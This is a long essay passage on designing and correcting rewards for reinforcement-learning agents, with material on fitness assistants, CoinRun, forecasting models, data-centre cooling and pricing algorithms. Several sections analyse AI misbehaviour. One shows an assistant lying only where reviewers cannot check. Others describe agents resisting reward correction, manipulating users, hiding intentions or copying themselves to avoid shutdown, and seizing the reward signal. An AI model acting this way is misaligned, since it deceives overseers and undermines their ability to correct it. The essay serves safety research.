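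None of these checks shows whether a change in someone's preferences was good, but a designer can at least ask users beforehand which changes they want. Carroll and colleagues note that their mathematics cannot directly represent such wishes, though people often express them. A shy student who signs up for a Spanish course partly to stop dreading conversation has agreed to the change that will later raise the tutor's ratings, whereas Bob never asked to become a conspiracy theorist.

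## Correcting the reward while the agent learns

Most of the failures described so far begin when a designer fixes a reward and an agent maximises it. Silver and Sutton would let the reward change. Their best reply to the objections is that the first reward can be wrong, as long as people notice the bad results and revise it in time. The theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rewards that designers choose without information about the agent's environment, and a revision after bad results uses such information.

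### Two levels of learning

Silver and Sutton suggest computing the reward with a neural network that the user's feedback can adjust. They describe this as bi-level optimisation, an arrangement in which an outer process changes the reward function while the agent learns to maximise it. If w stands for the adjustable settings of the reward function R, the two levels are

Inner: find the behaviour π(w) that maximises E[Σ R_w]

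Outer: find the settings w that maximise E[F(π(w))]

where F is the user's feedback on the behaviour that results. For a fitness assistant, the process would run as follows:

1. The user asks to get fitter, and the reward network turns heart rate, sleep and steps into one number.
2. The assistant tries things for some weeks and learns to raise that number.
3. The user reports how satisfied they are.
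4. The outer process adjusts the network, so that behaviour the user likes earns more.
5. The assistant goes on learning with the new reward.

The two fitness plans compared earlier show how this can work. With w points for each extra hour of sleep, plan A scored 10 − 0.2w and plan B scored 3 + 0.7w. Suppose the outer process starts with w at 4. The assistant chooses plan A, and after a month of short nights the user rates it 4 out of 10. The outer process raises w to 6, but plan A still scores higher, by 8.8 to 7.2, so the user has a similar month and gives the same rating. When w is raised to 10, plan B scores higher and the user's rating rises to 8. Over the three months, the user has supplied three ratings and the sensors about 270 daily readings. Silver and Sutton hope for this proportion, with a little human feedback directing a lot of learning from measurements.

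The designer no longer has to guess the weight, but still chooses which signals the network receives, which feedback counts as F and how often to ask for it. The second month also shows that the outer process can learn slowly, because many changes to the reward don't change the agent's behaviour.

Silver and Sutton apply the idea to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth to do so. They suggest that signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward long before that. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and change them when they see someone gaming the system or neglecting long-term well-being. They add that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also concede that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to step in, although the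 scheme depends on people doing so.

### The designer's criterion and the agent's reward

The separation between what the designer wants and what the agent receives is older than this proposal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, modelled it on evolution. Evolution favours animals that reproduce, but an animal feels hunger, thirst and curiosity, and these lead it to do things that usually help it reproduce. Singh and colleagues call the designer's criterion the fitness function. It gives a score F(h) to a whole history h of an agent learning in an environment. The best reward function is the one whose agents achieve the highest average fitness:

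r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

The average runs over all the environments the agent might face. Nothing in this definition requires r* to resemble F.

In one experiment, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with walls dividing it into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and which corners these are varies between environments. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step. The agent can't eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so drinking doesn't directly increase it.

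The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. An agent lived for 75,000 steps. Many of these rewards produced higher fitness than any reward based on hunger alone. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward penalises thirst by 0.04 points a step, although the designer doesn't care about thirst. With unlimited time, the agent could have learned from the food alone that it needed to drink, but the penalty taught it to drink early in its limited life. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe such rewards as a way to make up for an agent's limited computing power.

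The size of the penalty had to be about right. Some rewards valued quenched thirst so highly that the agent rarely ate. Like the reward that led the racing boat to circle its targets, these rewards treated a means as an end. Here, though, the search rejected them because agents with those rewards scored low on fitness, the outer criterion.

A second experiment put food in boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 rewards favoured opening boxes anyway, so the agent had practised by the time food appeared. Fitness during those 10,000 steps was zero for every reward, so a designer who looked only at that period could not have chosen between them.

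These results support Silver and Sutton's claim that the inner reward can differ from the goal and still serve it well. But the researchers had two advantages that the designer of a fitness assistant lacks. They could compute fitness exactly, because they had defined it as a count of steps. They could also fail thousands of times without harming anyone, since the agents that starved were simulated. Trying each of the 3,240 rewards for one lifetime takes 243 million simulated steps, while a user who tried one reward a month would need 270 years.

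### Treating a written reward as evidence

Singh and colleagues assumed that the designer's criterion was right and the agent was limited. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that the designer makes mistakes. It proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and consider the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

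In one example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only those two kinds of ground. The robot later meets lava, which her reward function doesn't cover. If it follows the reward function literally, it drives straight across the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour is, by her true objective, on the maps where she tested it:

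P(written reward | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability of each possible objective.

Suppose Alice could have written either "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass", and β is 1. If she dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 3 points more to her, and the formula gives a 95% chance that she writes "prefer dirt". If she dislikes dirt, the chance is 5%. A robot that starts out undecided and receives "prefer dirt" should be 95% sure that she dislikes grass. It learns nothing about lava, because neither route crossed any during testing, so her view of lava could not have affected which reward she wrote.

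The robot then has to act on that uncertainty. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step, the short route takes three steps and crosses two squares of lava, and the long route takes seven steps on dirt. The robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points to Alice.

| Value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −23 | −7 |
| 0 | −3 | −7 |
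| 10 | 17 | −7 |
| Average | −3 | −7 |

The short route is better on average, so a robot that maximises the average still drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the long one.

They tested the method on simulated maps that were 5% lava, while the maps Alice used had none. In the harder version, the robot saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers, with no label for lava. Robots that inferred Alice's objective crossed lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that followed her reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about a new kind of square, because the robot then headed for a target on which both agreed. Both kinds of robot did worse when Alice had defined the reward through a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target.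 The program sometimes classified lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The robot that inferred her objective had a harder task, because it had to explain behaviour planned on the sorted squares using a weighted sum of the raw numbers.

Suppose the designer of a fitness assistant tested its reward on gyms, walks and podcasts, but not on any plan involving medication. A reward with a heavy penalty for unnecessary drugs would have produced the same behaviour in those tests. Under this method, the assistant therefore shouldn't conclude from the written reward that the designer is indifferent to a drug that slows the heart, and it has a reason to ask before recommending one. Silver and Sutton's outer process would correct the reward only after a user had taken the drug and complained.

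Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything untested will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. They expect the method to be more useful for asking the designer follow-up questions. Their version also assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of known features, and that Alice's errors have no systematic pattern. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the first assumption and allows any objective for which the agent can do the probability calculation, at least approximately. But an agent cannot infer an objective that is missing from its list of possibilities, and a designer who has never thought of a harm may leave it off that list too.

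### How long a correction can wait

When the agent doesn't ask first, everything depends on how quickly someone notices the harm. Suppose a flawed reward leads to harm that starts at 1 unit, doubles every day and becomes irreversible at 1,000 units. If the harm begins just after a review, the next review will find:

| Days between reviews | Harm at the next review | Still reversible? |
|---|---|---|
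| 7 | 128 | Yes |
| 9 | 512 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,024 | No |
| 14 | 16,384 | No |

With a weekly review, the team can find the harm at about an eighth of the limit, but it then has less than three days to correct the reward. If the team takes three days to agree on a new reward and install it, the harm reaches 1,024 units and the correction comes too late. The correction also comes too late if nobody notices harm below 200 units. The team then finds nothing wrong at the first review, and by the second the harm has reached 16,384 units, just as it would with a fortnightly review.

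The right interval also depends on the agent. If a more capable agent causes harm that quadruples daily, the harm passes 1,000 units on the fifth day and reaches 16,384 by a weekly review. Harm that grows by a steady 1 unit a day takes nearly three years to reach 1,000, so a designer could review it every few months. The harm from poor lesson plans probably resembles this slow case. An agent that writes software and can copy its mistakes to thousands of computers is closer to the doubling case. A single fatal dose of medicine is irreversible from the start, so no schedule of reviews would be frequent enough.

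Silver and Sutton argue that the physical world limits how fast an agent can improve, since even a very clever agent can't finish a drug trial overnight. That is true of improvement by experiment, but the slowness may not give the designer more time to correct the reward, because it also delays the results that would reveal the mistake. In the heart-drug trial described earlier, researchers had to follow patients for an average of ten months before they knew that the drugs were killing people.

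### When no setting is good

Byrnes thinks bi-level optimisation fails even if the reviews happen promptly, because the outer process only chooses among settings that may all be dangerous with a very capable agent.

A third fitness plan, Plan C, involves sedating the user at night and bullying them into walking all day. It lowers their resting heart rate by 8 beats per minute and adds an hour of sleep and 5,000 steps.

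| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in resting heart rate | 6 beats | 2 beats | 8 beats |
| Change in nightly sleep | −0.2 hours | +0.7 hours | +1 hour |
| Extra daily steps | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Score with sleep at 4 points | 9.2 | 5.8 | 17 |
| Score with sleep at 10 points | 8 | 10 | 23 |

Plan C scores best on every measure, so it wins under any positive weights. However often the user complains, the outer process can't make plan A or B win by changing the weights unless it rewards the assistant for making some measure worse. Somebody has to add a new measure, such as whether the user agreed to the sedative.

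Byrnes acknowledges that Silver and Sutton's description is vague and that he may have misread it. Their reward network takes in the agent's interactions with the user as well as sensor readings, so it could in principle learn that protests in the conversation should lower the reward. This allows many more possible rewards than a weighted sum of three measures would. It also makes the reward depend more on what users say, which the agent can influence.

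In a footnote, Silver and Sutton offer a second reading of their scheme, in which human feedback is the agent's one overall objective and the agent builds its own inner reward as a means of achieving it. On that reading, the agent gains directly from every report of satisfaction, however it was obtained, so all the evidence about flattery applies.

On the bi-level reading, the agent's incentive depends on which reward it uses to judge its future. Suppose there is no plan C and sleep earns 4 points, so the assistant follows plan A and scores 9.2 a month. The user is about to have the weight on sleep raised to 10, after which the assistant will follow plan B.

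- An assistant that judges the future by today's reward sees plan B as worth only 5.8. The correction would cost it 3.4 points a month, or about 41 over a year, so it has a reason to prevent the correction.
- An assistant that counts whatever reward it will receive expects 10 points a month after the change. It has no objection, but it would do even better if the user set the weight at 100, since plan B would then score 73. So it has a reason to talk the user into that.

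Neither incentive matters while the agent is too weak to act on it or doesn't plan past the next review. Byrnes expects future agents to be strong enough. Just as someone who plans well packs a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed, he says, a sufficiently good planner with a bad goal would prepare for the chance that people will switch it off or edit it, perhaps by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. A designer could have the agent plan only an hour ahead, but Byrnes points out that this gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

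### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Even a perfectly corrected reward may not give the agent the goal the designer intended. The reward shapes the agent's behaviour in the situations it meets in training, and several goals may fit that behaviour equally well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent learns an unintended goal and pursues it in new situations.

The standard demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses a video game called CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps through a level and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent could still avoid obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level because it had learned to go right.

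The reward was correct throughout, unlike in failures where an agent exploits a flawed measure, and revising it would not have helped. As long as every coin sits at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same points under any reward for coins. The designer needs training levels where the two goals lead to different places, but has to suspect that the agent might learn to go right instead of getting the coin before building them. Alice's robot had the same problem in reverse, because it could not tell from her reward whether she minded lava.

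An agent that keeps learning after deployment will often correct such an error by itself. If the CoinRun agent went on training after the coins moved, it would run to the end, receive nothing and gradually change its behaviour. Byrnes accepts this, and in the discussion below his essay he tells other commenters not to overrate goal misgeneralisation for agents of the kind Silver and Sutton describe. He makes two exceptions:

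- Some actions can't be undone. An agent that edits its own reward function or copies itself to another computer gets its lesson too late.
- An agent may avoid the situation that would teach it something. A tutor that has wrongly learned to avoid conversation practice will never see the marks it brings.

One commenter thinks this leaves out the most important cases. Human values have to cover questions that ordinary life doesn't raise, such as whether suffering matters in a mind that runs on a computer. An agent could reach either answer without contradicting any reward it had received. Byrnes replied that he had set aside these subtler differences from human values because Silver and Sutton's proposal didn't yet meet the more basic requirement of preventing an agent from scheming against people.

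The agent might also learn to pursue the reward signal itself. Such an agent would follow every revision, but it would also have a reason to take control of the signal. *Physics of RL*, a post from 2026, uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training favours this. In the model, more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety can outweigh a very low initial chance of it. Intuitively, a rule like "find out what earns points here" works in every game, whereas "go right" works in only one. If that carries over to real systems, the varied training that would correct the CoinRun agent's goal could encourage reward-seeking instead. The model is a hypothesis about training, which the post offers as a step towards a science of the subject.

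### Misbehaviour that nobody sees

The outer process depends entirely on what people observe. In a 2025 essay, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that this is a fatal weakness for a large class of rewards. He calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and its results. He puts almost every reward function in the research literature in this class, including those for language models. He expects such rewards to eventually produce agents that act obedient while looking for a chance to do serious harm.

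A penalty for lying applies only to lies that somebody detects. Suppose an assistant attempts 100 tasks, and a false report of success saves it effort worth 1 point. A reviewer can check 90 of the tasks and deducts 5 points for each false report found.

| Assistant's policy | Gain from false reports | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always lies | 100 | −450 | −350 |
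| Lies only where the reviewer can't check | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The selective liar scores highest, so training favours it. Suppose the designer raises the penalty to 50 points. The constant liar's score drops to −4,400, but the selective liar still gets 10 because the reviewer can't tell it apart from the honest assistant.

The argument holds only if the agent can tell which tasks nobody will check. If the reviewer could check any task and picked 90 at random, each lie would lower the assistant's score by 3.5 points on average, and honesty would score best. So unpredictable checks can help a great deal, but not with falsehoods that no reviewer could detect even when looking, such as a flaw in a safety argument too complicated for anyone to follow.

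In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says he doesn't think this describes most language models so far, because they get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, and people who write kindly are usually not hiding a plan to betray the reader. Training on human feedback then selects kind behaviour without changing the share of it that is only strategic. But training that rewards success by any means can raise that share, and he cites reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more. The agents in Silver and Sutton's proposal would learn mainly from reward and have far fewer human examples to build on. Byrnes says his figures for how much of language models' ability comes from imitation are guesses, and he supports the forecast with reasoning about algorithms rather than experiments.

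He suggests instead a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking. He believes the human brain has rewards like this, and that they are why people can feel bad about a theft nobody will discover. He hasn't found a way to write one for a machine, and he agreed with a commenter that the pessimistic argument also applies to at least some such rewards.

Readers discussing *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* also questioned whether the reviewer has to stay so limited. One suggested starting with a trustworthy overseer and using each trustworthy assistant to help supervise the next, more capable one. The share of tasks that nobody can check would then stay small as the agents improved. Byrnes called this a valid counterargument to part of his essay and revised that part, though he doubts the plan for other reasons. One weakness is that a selective liar that passed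 as honest would go on to help supervise its successors.

### The case for ordinary debugging

Engineers already correct rewards all the time, using what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train the agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the behavior, they switch the agent off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For the racing boat, they could add points for passing waypoints around the course or remove the targets it was circling. Byrnes calls this "a great approach for today" and expects it to work for some time. He and his critics disagree about whether it will stop working before anyone finds something better.

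On DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes reproduces, Silver said "I don't want to claim that we have the answers" and called for an enormous amount of research. But he thinks a system whose overall goal is human well-being would change course once its paperclips began to distress people, and might be safer than one with a fixed goal. Sutton is more dismissive of the worry. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he said of threatening AIs, "They don't even exist yet. And already we're worried." Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton's own essay is about systems that don't exist yet, and that they reason confidently about how those systems will learn. That is a fair answer to the remark, but it doesn't show that his own predictions about those systems are right.

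One commenter on Byrnes's essay sketched a reply that someone sympathetic to Silver might make. On this view, making an AI do what people want is a normal engineering problem, and engineers will have many chances to practise on agents that can't yet do anything catastrophic. Another commenter argued that commercial pressure will help, because an agent is of little use if it writes papers that look good but are wrong, or code that passes tests but doesn't work. Companies may therefore have to solve reward hacking before they can build very capable agents.

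Byrnes replied that companies can get useful work without solving it. They could give a person a reward button and advise them to press it only when they are sure they won't regret it. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, the person waits until the money is in the bank and has passed an audit. People can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. This reward is purely grounded, and Byrnes thinks it would work well until the agent became able to seize the button. It would also fail for tasks whose results people can't judge even afterwards. His example is AI safety research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct.

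A third objection was that an agent might learn never to coerce people while it is still weak, when any attempt earns a bad rating, and keep that habit once it is strong. Byrnes compares this to a chess program that learns early on that losing its queen is bad. A good program later discovers positions in which giving up the queen wins the game. An agent clever enough to run a company would presumably re-examine its early habits too, though the comparison assumes that it keeps exploring as freely as a chess program, which can lose games without harm.

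Experience since then partly supports each side. In April 2025, Byrnes, a critic of Silver and Sutton, expected AI companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 very soon, without any new ideas. More than a year later, METR's estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do still varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored cheating. Debugging has evidently been harder than even he expected.

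OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update, on the other hand, was a quick and successful correction. The company could make it because the harm was visible, the model did nothing to resist, and the previous version was still available. But the correction came from people who looked at the answers and decided they were bad, not from users' ratings, which the flattery tended to raise. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, satisfaction ratings would be at the outer level, so a designer who adopts the scheme needs a further check that can overrule them.

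In early 2026, Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, told Byrnes that coding agents had made him slightly less pessimistic. They worked on long tasks, stopped when they had finished and waited for the next instruction, which he had expected to be much harder to achieve. Byrnes answered that he was worried about a later kind of AI with a different disposition, which gets its abilities from reinforcement learning and planning instead of imitation. His forecast is therefore hard to test on present systems, since their good behaviour doesn't count against it. A few months after the interview, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI can revise the reward those agents learn from next, but that won't undo the break-in.

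## Testing whether a task suits a measured reward

A designer can look for most of these failures before training starts. Six checks cover them, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. The measure still follows the intended objective when the agent searches hard. To test this, the designer runs searches of increasing strength against the measure, in a simulator or on past records. People then judge the winners by a slower, better method that the search never used. The check holds only up to the strongest search whose winners were still good.
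2. The agent can't reach the instrument or sway the person who reports. The designer traces every step from the event to the reward, then gives a team the agent's permissions and a prize for raising the number dishonestly. For human reports, the designer compares satisfaction with a fact that persuasion can't change, such as whether the booking exists.
3. Every important side effect has a measure or a limit. The designer asks the people who could lose from the agent's success what they fear. Each fear needs either a term in the reward or a rule that separate software enforces. Feeding that software forbidden actions shows whether it blocks them.
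4. Results arrive soon enough to learn from. The evidence is the number of comparable results per month, set against the number needed to tell a good action from a bad one.
5. Harm shows while someone can still undo it. The designer plants a harmless fault without warning the reviewers and times how long they take to find and fix it. A real harm of that kind must take much longer to become permanent.
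6. Someone who gains nothing from a high score has the authority to change the reward. A name in a document is weak evidence. A drill in which that person stops the agent and installs a new reward is better.

Passing five checks doesn't make up for failing the sixth. For example, an agent rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have had quick, accurate measurements that nobody had tampered with, and its patients would still have died. Proof checking passes nearly all the checks once someone has correctly translated the question into a formal language.

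If the measure fails under strong search, the designer can limit the search or score the agent's actions directly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls rewards that score actions directly deontological, and gives imitating human actions as an example. With such a reward, a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can't reward an agent for curing it.

### Forecasting events that later resolve

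A forecasting model reads a question, such as whether a bill will pass by June, and reports a probability p. Once the answer is known, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the model receives

R = −(p − y)²

The squared error is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Suppose the true chance is 0.7. The average cost of reporting 0.7 is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

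and the average cost of reporting 0.9 is

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

If the true chance is q and the model reports p, the average Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The model can't change the first part, which comes from the event's uncertainty. The second part is zero only when the model reports q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Searching harder for a low Brier score therefore leads towards the true probability, whereas searching harder for a high exam mark eventually finds the exam's flaws.

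In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model with this reward on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions. The combined forecasts of seven runs scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. The market's prices did best, at 0.151. In a simulation with one small bet on every question, the model still made $52 profit on $433, almost entirely on questions where the market was close to even.

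Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model that also finds its own evidence by searching news articles published up to a given date. It then reports a probability for each possible answer. On events from March to May 2026, training cut the model's squared-error score from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers scored 0.771, and the betting crowd still did better than the trained model. These scores aren't comparable with Turtel's because they add up the errors for all the answers.

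To find out where the gain came from, the researchers gave other models the articles that the trained and untrained versions had each found. These models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained version's articles. When the trained and untrained versions used the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, so most of the improvement came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

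### A good score that training distorts

A strictly proper score doesn't help if the training method alters it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, has the model answer the same question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When Turtel and colleagues used GRPO without safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, though some answers turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

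Ye and colleagues derive the reason. With the division, training pulls the model towards a distorted probability for each answer k:

q̃(k) ∝ q(k) / σ(k)

Here q(k) is the true probability, and σ(k) is how widely the model's scores would vary if k turned out to be the answer. (This leaves out a small constant that keeps the division stable.)

Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 0.7 and the model's answers all lie close to 0.7. A small change in the model's answer changes the score by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 times that amount if the outcome is yes, and by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times that amount if it is no. Dividing each outcome's chance by its factor gives yes a weight of 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 and no a weight of 0.3/1.4 = 0.21, so the model is pulled towards 1.17/1.38, or about 0.84. In this example, each step multiplies the odds by 7/3. The target moves from 0.84 to 0.93 and then 0.97, although the true chance is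 still 0.7.

In their tests, the division made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the model's most likely answer was right, so a designer who checked only accuracy would have missed the fault. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns of this drift towards 0% and 100%, and suggests stopping training early as one remedy. The evidence for the first check therefore has to include the training method as well as the reward formula.

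### Waiting for the answer

Many questions take weeks or months to resolve. Both teams avoided most of the wait by training on events whose results were already known, while showing the model only earlier news. Ye and colleagues also used each event to score forecasts made on several dates, which gave them 3,965 training cases from 1,028 events. The improvement over training on one date per event was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

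Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts works only if it doesn't already know what happened. Ye and colleagues used events that took place after their starting model's release. Turtel and colleagues showed each question once, because on a second pass the model could learn the answers instead of how to forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live events with the same squared-error reward and saves a new version of the model each day.

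None of these methods provides results for a question about 2050, and success on past questions may not carry over to other uses. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that one model trained on tens of thousands of questions drawn from the news has not been tested with real money or in expert tournaments.

### When the forecast changes the event

The calculation with 0.7 and 0.9 assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which it does. A newspaper's AI announces the chance p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual chance then becomes

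f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Putting some announcements into this formula and applying the squared-error score gives:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance afterwards | Average cost to the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Announcing 10%, 60% or 90% is honest, because each figure is correct once readers have reacted to it. But the forecaster gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run very likely. Even a forecaster restricted to honest reports would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, since the penalty is 0.09 for both. The score rewards predictability, and a bank that is almost sure to fail is as predictable as one that is almost sure to survive.

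Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For questions with two answers, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecast's effect on the event is limited, some scoring rule makes the best-scoring report as accurate as the designer likes. But such a rule makes accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more answers, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that level of accuracy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a different model of how forecasts affect events and finds that no strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting optimal, except possibly when the true chance is 0.5.

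Changing the training can help more. A forecaster tends to settle on an honest report if it adjusts its report while treating the event's probability as fixed, then repeats this with the probability that results from the new report. Which honest report it reaches depends on where it started. Training on past events also gives the model no reward for influence, since its forecasts can't change them. Rewarding published forecasts as they come true can reward influence, because those forecasts may affect the outcome.

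### A thermometer with money on it

People can also falsify the reading that resolves a forecast. Polymarket used a temperature sensor at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on the city's daily high. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the sensor's reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. It had also jumped unexpectedly on 6 April. Bets on the two spikes won $14,000 and $20,000 (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*).

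Weather enthusiasts noticed spikes in the readings from an airport sensor that Polymarket used. France's weather agency filed a police complaint about tampering, though the cause was unconfirmed, and Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport. Suspicion fell on people, and nobody suggested that an AI was involved.

Both forecasting models trained on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. A model that can only search old articles can't tamper with a thermometer whose reading settles a question, but a false reading would still reward it for the wrong forecast. If the designer later lets the model place bets or hire people, the designer has to check again whether it can influence the results.

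### Cooling a data centre

Silver and Sutton list data-centre cooling among the tasks that reinforcement learning has mastered, citing Google's system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count that system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. The controller may instead have predicted the effect of each setting and chosen the best one. The checks apply either way, because the software chose its actions to improve a measured result.

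Google and DeepMind built a version in 2016 that only made recommendations, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The later version controls the equipment directly. Google's description, as DIGIT quotes it, gives these steps:

1. Every five minutes, the controller collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
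3. The controller picks the actions that use the least energy within a set of safety constraints.
4. A separate local control system verifies those actions.

When people carried out the AI's recommendations, cooling used around 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). When the AI controlled the cooling directly, the improvement was 12% at first and about 30% after nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool*. These are Google's own figures. The 40% and the 30% may have been measured from different starting points, so direct control did not necessarily do worse.

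Energy use alone would be a bad reward because a controller could minimize it by switching the cooling off. The reward worked because engineers had decided beforehand how hot the equipment could get and how much pressure it could withstand. Networks predicted temperature and pressure an hour ahead, and the controller ruled out any change predicted to push either past its limit.

A limit rules out an action, while a penalty in the reward still allows it if the gains are large enough. Suppose turning down a chiller earns an agent 30 points for saving energy but overheats the computers by 4 degrees. With a penalty of 5 points a degree, the agent still gains 10 points, so it turns the chiller down unless a limit prevents it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes research that compared the two approaches. Training a controller to imitate existing practice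 and then correcting its unsafe actions led to far fewer overheating violations than adjusting the reward did, and it still saved substantial power.

Limits also depend on measurement. If 99 racks of computers are at 22°C and one is at 42°C, the average is 22.2°C, which hides the hot rack. The same review describes a method that checks each rack instead of assuming a uniform temperature.

Some limits are easier to guarantee than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes live trials of reinforcement learning in the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The controller could guarantee limits on its own actions, such as the range of a setting, but could only predict whether a future sensor reading would stay within bounds.

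Prediction is least reliable when the agent has just started to learn. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) notes that the risk of overheating is highest during early exploration, and proposes requiring the agent to stay close at all times to the standard set by the older rule-based controllers.

Cooling computers gives fast feedback. A reading every five minutes makes 288 a day, or about 79,000 in nine months. But a controller that directs cold air could, in principle, cool the thermometers better than the computers, and a designer would need independent sensors inside the machines to rule this out. An electricity meter also doesn't measure the water that some cooling systems evaporate to save power.

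### Programs that learn to set prices

Profit is another of Silver and Sutton's grounded signals, and a seller can count it exactly. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with simple learning programs in a simulated market. In each round, every program took the previous round's prices as input, set its own price and received its profit as reward. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

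The pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, the price sellers would settle on if each cared only about the current round. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both prices then climbed back gradually.

An invented example shows why keeping prices high is more profitable than undercutting a rival. Two shops each earn 10 a day at the high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 15 that day, then 4, 6 and 8 over the next three days while prices recover. It makes 33 over the four days, compared with 40 if it had left its price alone. A program that counted only today's profit would cut its price, which would benefit customers, but a program that plans further ahead learns to keep its price high.

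The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market much simpler than a real one. At one price change a minute, half a million rounds would take almost a year.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations. In areas with two stations, profit margins rose only where both had adopted pricing software. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from abrupt changes in their pricing, and could not see how it had learned.

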